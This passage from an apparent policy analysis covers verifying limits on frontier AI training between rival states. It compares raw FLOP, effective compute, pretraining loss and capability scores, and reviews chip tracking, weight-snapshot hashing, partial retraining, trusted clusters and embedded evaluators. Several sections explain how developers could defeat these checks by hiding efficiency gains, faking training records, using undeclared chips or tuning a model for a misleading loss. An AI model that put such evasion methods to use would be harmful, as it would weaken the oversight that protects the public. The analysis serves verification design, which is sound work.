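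The US government kept raising the limit as computers improved. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) gave limits of 28,000 and 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the destination. By 2002 the threshold for "countries of concern" was 190,000 MTOPS, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2006). Governments can evidently revise a technical threshold quickly when they are loosening it, but a FLOP limit would have to be lowered.

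Raising the limit couldn't fix the CTP formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap, ordinary chips had become very good at operations on short numbers, which could make their scientific computing power appear up to twice as great as it was. CTP also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and matter more for national security. The Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the problem in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed on a replacement formula in December 2005, and the American rule took effect in April 2006.

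The replacement is *Adjusted Peak Performance*, or APP:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

A hypothetical computer has 100 processors, each performing 4 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second. Each processor has an R of 0.01, so the computer's unweighted speed is 1 trillion operations per second. With ordinary processors, its APP is 0.3 WT, well below the limit, but with vector processors of the same raw speed, its APP is 0.9 WT, which exceeds the limit.

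The Bureau calls the 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two types compare across a range of applications. More rigorous formulas would have included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, but they either raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The governments therefore chose a crude weight that officials can apply using a data sheet.

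To carry over some older CTP limits, officials looked for a chip whose CTP was at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. An AI office could do the same whenever it changed its reference method, by recalculating the last approved model's effective compute under the new method and starting the next step from there. This would keep the change of unit from accidentally enlarging anyone's allowance.

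### Who would decide, and how often

MAGIC would combine the scientific and political roles in one agency. Miotti and Wasil's treaty gives the decision to governments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft lets technical staff propose changes that a council must approve. None of the three separates choosing the measure from calculating its value. In a division modeled on the climate rules, governments would choose the reference method, scale and test, and a scientific panel would calculate A.

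Kyoto's requirement that governments then adopt each new value is a poor model for AI, because a state could keep its existing allowance by delaying adoption. It would be safer to let the panel's figure take effect unless governments voted it down within, say, a month. But they may well refuse to give a panel that much power, since raising A from 3 to 10 would cut the permitted FLOP by 70 per cent.

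The AI proposals range from a yearly meeting (Miotti and Wasil) to a review of compute thresholds every couple of months (Heim and Koessler). If efficiency grows 10× a year, a conversion factor is off by 10× after a year but only by about 1.5× after two months. In a restart, the factor matters most when a developer applies for a step, so the panel could update it before every gate and whenever someone reports a major invention.

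### Runs that have already begun

Suppose the limit is 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and the official conversion factor, A, is 3. A developer may then use up to 1.33 × 10^26 raw FLOP. If the panel later finds that A was really 10, a finished run of that size used 1.33 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, more than three times the limit.

Kyoto's rule would treat the run as lawful, which is fair to a developer who followed the official figure. But applied to a run still in progress, the rule would let a developer finish a model that officials already knew was too large. A climate treaty can correct a miscounted tonne of methane in the next period, whereas a single training run might produce a dangerous model. The rules for a restart could therefore exempt finished runs from any penalty but apply the new factor immediately to unfinished ones. Unless evaluators have tested and passed the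 larger model, the next step should start from the approved limit of 4 × 10^26, so that the panel's mistake does not permanently raise the allowance.

The office should also record C and A separately for every run. The IPCC's experts found it hard to switch to a different climate metric because studies often report only the CO2-equivalent total, not the amount of each gas.

### One factor or several

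Each class of training method could have its own factor, just as APP has two weights. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers some support from experiments with small models. Improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5×. Scale-dependent improvements made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A single factor measured in small runs would miss these scale-dependent improvements.

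Classes also create boundaries that companies can exploit. The APP rule defines a vector processor partly by registers that hold at least 64 numbers. A manufacturer could in principle build registers that hold only 63 and cut its computer's APP by two thirds. AI developers could redesign a training method to fit a favourable class far more easily than a chip maker could redesign a chip. Classes based on the size of the run would be harder to exploit, and they would fit the earlier finding that small runs and frontier runs need different factors.

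### A cautious default, with appeals

Climate negotiators can adopt the central estimate because its uncertainty is 40 per cent, but the estimates Barnett quotes for AI differ twentyfold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future post-training methods. Regulators setting an official factor could similarly choose a high value of A and let developers appeal.

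Kyoto's review process is a rough model for appeals. Expert teams made up mainly of government nominees review each developed country's figures and report to the parties, who decide. If a country hasn't used the agreed methods, the parties apply agreed adjustments to its figures. A developer that thought the default too high could likewise let inspectors compare its method with the reference in side-by-side training runs. The default would stay in force during the appeal, much as the EU's duties do while the Commission considers a challenge.

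Only developers with inefficient methods would have a reason to appeal. Unusually efficient developers would accept the default, so a default equal to the average would allow them the largest real steps. The default therefore has to be near the top of the plausible range for leading companies, and rivals or inspectors should be able to appeal against a factor that is too low.

### Why report a gain?

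Methane traps the same amount of heat whichever country emits it. The IPCC works from published research, and at the 2023 workshop its experts said they had not assessed hydrogen because no literature on it was available at the time. An AI panel that relied on published research would miss methods that companies kept secret, and those may raise A the most.

Reporting such a method would also reduce a state's allowance. Suppose two rival states each have an A of 3 and a limit of 4 × 10^26 effective FLOP, and one finds a method that doubles its A to 6. The table shows the largest training run each could then do, in true effective compute.

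| What the finder does | Finder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method secret | 8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Reports it; each state has its own factor | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Reports it; both states share one factor | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Reporting halves the finder's largest run whether the conversion factor is shared or separate. Separate factors are more accurate, but they also remove the finder's whole lead, which gives it the strongest reason not to report. A shared factor preserves the lead because it also shrinks the rival's largest run, even though the rival may not have the method. The rival would presumably refuse to accept the new figure without seeing the method.

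The AI research closest to this problem is about how to count compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier call for standards that leave less room for strategic gaming and that companies and countries apply consistently. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that industry has standards for carbon emissions but none for documenting compute use. Both deal with C, which is easier to check than A.

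Under the APP rule, officials assume that a computer can run operations simultaneously if the manufacturer claims so in a manual or brochure, so a company can't advertise one speed and declare another. An AI office could borrow this approach and hold developers to what they tell customers and investors about their efficiency. But this would discourage companies from publishing anything about their efficiency, since the office could use it as evidence for a smaller allowance.

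It might work better to let a state keep part of any gain it reports. The office could count a reported doubling as 1.4× until the next gate. If it discovered a concealed doubling, it could count it in full immediately and delay the state's next step. The state's largest run would then be about 5.7 × 10^26 effective FLOP if it reported the method, against 8 × 10^26 if it kept the method secret. This would reduce the incentive to conceal but not remove it, and it would work only if concealment carried a real risk of discovery.

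## What states could verify under each unit

Concealing an efficiency gain is risky only if inspectors can discover it, and what they would need to see depends on the unit. Suppose two rival states have agreed to a first escalation step, from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. One declares a run at the new limit, and the other sends an inspector. The developer used 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, so the run took about 117 days.

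*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the inspector's job into four questions, which are whether the declared run happened as described, whether it obeyed the rule, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are undeclared chips. The choice of unit mainly affects the second question. Inspectors can't measure the loss or capability of a model they don't know exists, so a rule in those units needs as much chip monitoring as a rule in FLOP.

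### Finding the chips

Sastry and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are intangible and easy to share, while chips are physical objects with a very concentrated supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre.

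Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Governments would do better because they also have intelligence services and can demand sales records. But even if they traced the 98.5 per cent that Plan A's planners expect, about 300,000 chips would remain untraced, three times as many as the declared run used.

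Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size could match the declared 10^26 FLOP run in about 16 months, under the same assumptions that gave the earlier four-month figure. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, so *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden chips will be the first check to fail as better methods shrink the runs that matter.

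### Weight snapshots and partial retraining

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what known chips have been doing. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that practically no other data would produce. The developer would keep the copy and a full training record: the settings, the data in order, and regular checkpoints of the whole model.

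Inspectors would then pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide a record of the training that produced the hashed piece of the model.

Inspectors need few checks to find evidence of a large run. A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy at least 13 per cent of a stock of 100,000 H100s for a year, so 18 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of it. The table applies Shavit's formula to three limits, assuming H100s running at full speed for a year and the same 90 per cent chance of detection.

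| Limit on training | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 | 1,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 75 | 7,600 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 760,000 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the formula behind this estimate guarantees its chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't show a violation. An intended 4× step could therefore become almost an 8× step before inspectors were likely to notice.

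A matching hash still doesn't prove that the training record is true. To test the record, inspectors would retrain small segments of the run. They would load one checkpoint, feed in the recorded data and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. (Small hardware differences prevent an exact match.)

If the record of the declared run has 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. Retraining the sample would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 69 days on 1,000 H100s. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints, and each may take up terabytes.

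All this assumes that a false segment fails the test. Shavit cites attacks that fooled the original version of the method and leaves a provably secure version to future research. Committing to pretraining data before the run starts makes a false record much harder to construct, but a developer can't do this for the data that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

*OVIG* (2026) continues the work on partial retraining. A company trains a model for a customer and commits to its records, then a committee replays randomly chosen parts of the training. The company gets paid only if every replayed part passes. But the customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training procedure, which no state would do for a frontier run.

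### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use and other physical signs. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

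States could set up the last three at fairly short notice. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and anyone hiding a similar project would have to keep a group of about that size quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that the group will shrink as AI takes over engineering work. They also expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable to circumvention until engineers have built them and experts have tried hard to break them.

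The sensors would support *compute accounting*, in which inspectors estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the declared total. In the example, the developer declares 40 per cent utilisation. If the chips really ran at 50 per cent, they performed an extra 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest run allowed before the step. An error of this size in measuring the declared run would be tolerable, since it would turn a 4× step into a 5× step. It would be much more serious if the extra work trained an undeclared second model.

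In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement. These are the ones that bear most directly on the declared run:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, power metering, cloud providers' billing records |
| Near term | Chip registry, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | FLOP meters inside chips, proof of training such as Shavit's, tamper-resistant devices that check a chip's work |
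| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments have signed for it |

H100s already have counters that record FLOP, but these were built for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari estimates that developing secure meters and getting them into enough chips would take six to eight years or more. Ansari suggests that the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find, since no chip can withstand every attack by a state that owns it.

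Equipment outside the chips might arrive sooner. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Such a device would make it harder to move a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it wouldn't directly reveal the training run.

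If states signed an agreement now, they would have to rely on cruder methods. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, though this would stop all the work the chips were doing.

### Effective compute: checking the recipe

The inspector could perhaps use the methods above to confirm that the declared run took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. To find the run's effective compute, the inspector would also need the efficiency factor A, which depends on the developer's code, data and training recipe.

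Training recipes and data are much more sensitive than a list of data centres. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Knowing a site's location lets an adversary target it but not copy it, whereas anyone who reads a training recipe can use it. If an inspector brought home a method that tripled training efficiency, the effect on their country's training would be like tripling its chips. Training data could also reveal what a government wants to use its models for.

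A *trusted cluster* could keep most of this secret. The inspector's side would supply and secure the chips so it could trust the results. The developer's side would control the building and everything that left it. The cluster would have no outside connection, and its only output would be an agreed answer.

To verify effective compute, an inspector could first have the developer commit to its training recipe by handing over a hash of it. The cluster would then train models of several sizes with both the recipe and the reference method, and calculate A. Once the developer started the full run, inspectors would retrain random segments of it to confirm that the developer was using the same recipe. Without that last check, a developer could submit an inefficient recipe for the test and train with a better one.

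For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the tenfold extrapolation discussed earlier requires test runs of around 10^25 FLOP, each of which would occupy almost 10,000 H100s for a month. That is a much larger cluster than Baker and colleagues envision, and both states would have to trust a facility large enough to train a strong model itself.

Even the answer is sensitive, because A shows how far ahead the developer is. To reveal less, the cluster could report only whether the planned run is within the limit. But if the inspector knew that A was between 1 and 100, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow it to within a factor of 1.8. The agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as how much each answer reveals.

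The test also leaves out most of post-training, where the recipe includes thousands of tasks and the model produces much of its own data. Effective compute requires the most disclosure of the four units and still gives an incomplete figure.

### Pretraining loss: a sealed text

Loss is much easier to check once the inspector has the right model. Each state could supply half of an unpublished test text, written after the model's training data ended. Both would give a neutral party hashes of their halves in advance, so that neither could change its half later. The developer would bring the model to the trusted cluster, and the neutral party would run the test, which would produce a single number, the loss.

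Dividing the total loss by the length of the text would account for differences between tokenizers. The states would still have to agree on the text's mix of languages, code and other material, since each would prefer text its own models predict best.

The test takes little compute. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, which 16 H100s could do in under two hours. Each text could be used in only one round of tests, in case a developer learned what was in it.

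Confirming that this is the right model is harder, because the developer could bring an earlier checkpoint with a higher loss. Shavit's snapshots would help, since the inspector could compare the model's parameters with the hashes from the chips. But the inspector could not tell from the snapshots whether the developer had deliberately trained the model to have a misleading loss, for instance with an unusual training schedule. A verified loss is therefore good evidence of how well that base model predicts, but weaker evidence of how capable the finished model will be.

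### Capability index: evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which comes close to what verifying a capability limit requires. An evaluator who stays for months can see which models exist, talk to staff and notice when a test setup is weaker than the company's own.

However, a company that promises to admit evaluators it finds acceptable might still refuse a rival state's evaluators, who would learn about its methods and plans just by being there. A government could send evaluators from a third country, but the rival would then have to trust their skill as well as their honesty.

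A trusted cluster could run the benchmarks instead. It would also keep the tests secret, which matters if they contain dangerous information about biological weapons or if a developer could train on them. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. But such pilots involve cooperative partners, and Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers could break current hardware protections.

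A fixed set of tests is easy to run in isolation, but it probably won't show the most a model can do. To find that, evaluators need to look at failures, change the prompts and tools, and try again, and they learn something about the model from every result they see. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information human auditors receive, or using AI auditors whose memory the developer can have wiped afterwards. Both states would have to trust an AI auditor, which would be difficult because distrust of AI is the reason for the agreement.

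### How the units compare

The ratings below are judgements, made by applying the four tests from the first section to rival states. They assume that inspectors can already account for most of the chips.

| Unit | Tracks capability | Known before training | A rival can check | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Poorly once methods improve | Yes | Fairly well for large runs | Fairly, but better methods get round it |
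| Effective compute | As well as its performance measure | Roughly, from small runs | Poorly without the recipe | Poor |
| Pretraining loss | Well for base models; misses reinforcement learning | Fairly well, and measurable during the run | Well, if inspectors can identify the model | Poor |
| Capability index | Best of the four | No | Moderately, with long access | Moderate |

Raw FLOP are the easiest unit to know in advance and the hardest to game, but they are the worst guide to capability, which the steps are supposed to control. Loss is the easiest to check once inspectors have the right model. It is easier to check at that point than Heim and Koessler's rating suggested, because inspectors can measure it in a secure facility with little compute and without learning the training recipe.

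### Honest errors and deliberate ones

An unintentional error can overstate or understate a measurement, and states can reduce its effect by measuring the runs before and after a step the same way. If a power meter overstates every run by 20 per cent, the ratio between two runs is still correct. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty in a capability score. The agreement can then set its margins to match the errors that remain.

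Deliberate errors all bias the result in the same direction, and whoever makes them will target the quantity that inspectors measure worst. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. Precise FLOP meters would add little if inspectors had no idea how many chips were missing. The best general defence is to make the developer commit to its records before inspectors choose what to check, so that it can't prepare only the parts they will look at.

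The inspecting state can't tell from a wrong figure alone which kind of error produced it. Baker and colleagues suggest responding gradually to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The inspecting state could then ask for more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. An agreement would soon collapse if it treated every discrepancy as cheating, but excusing every discrepancy below 25 per cent would let the state in the example hide its extra 10^26 FLOP.

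### A FLOP ceiling with a trigger that only tightens

States can use more than one unit. Shavit's paper outlines a combined rule under which a model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP of reinforcement learning on code may not exceed a certain score. Ansari likewise argues that compute limits will eventually need capability evaluations alongside them.

For a restart, the raw FLOP limit could serve as a ceiling, and a measure of efficiency could lower it:

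permitted FLOP = the smaller of the ceiling and (effective limit / A)

Suppose both limits are 4 × 10^26 and A is 1 for the method behind the last approved model. If the trusted cluster finds that A is now 3, the developer may use 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP. If it finds that A is 0.5, the developer may still use only 4 × 10^26 FLOP, because a low estimate can't raise the raw FLOP limit.

This limits the damage if a developer deceives the inspectors. If it conceals the improvement and the true A is 3, the run is three times too large in effective compute, as it would have been under a rule in raw FLOP alone. But under a limit on loss or capability with no FLOP ceiling, a developer that found a way to distort the measure could keep adding chips.

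Loss and the capability index could also act as triggers. If the declared model's loss fell below a set level during pretraining, or a checkpoint scored 5 points above the last approved model on the index, the developer would stop training and go to a gate, however many FLOP it had left. To avoid a gate, a developer would have to distort every measure at once, which is harder than distorting one. More triggers would also mean more false alarms, which a rival might use to cause delays. A fixed deadline for each evaluation would limit that abuse.

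The FLOP limit gives protection only while it is too low for a dangerous run. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a developer that hides a year's progress could take a 40× step in effective compute without breaking the limit. Lowering the limit would help, but by Shavit's formula, each tenfold cut requires about ten times as many chip inspections worldwide. A trigger that sends the model to evaluators doesn't require these extra inspections, because inspectors can keep looking for the same large runs. It would therefore be better to use loss and capability to trigger a gate, and to lower the FLOP limit only when evaluators find that models within it have become dangerous.
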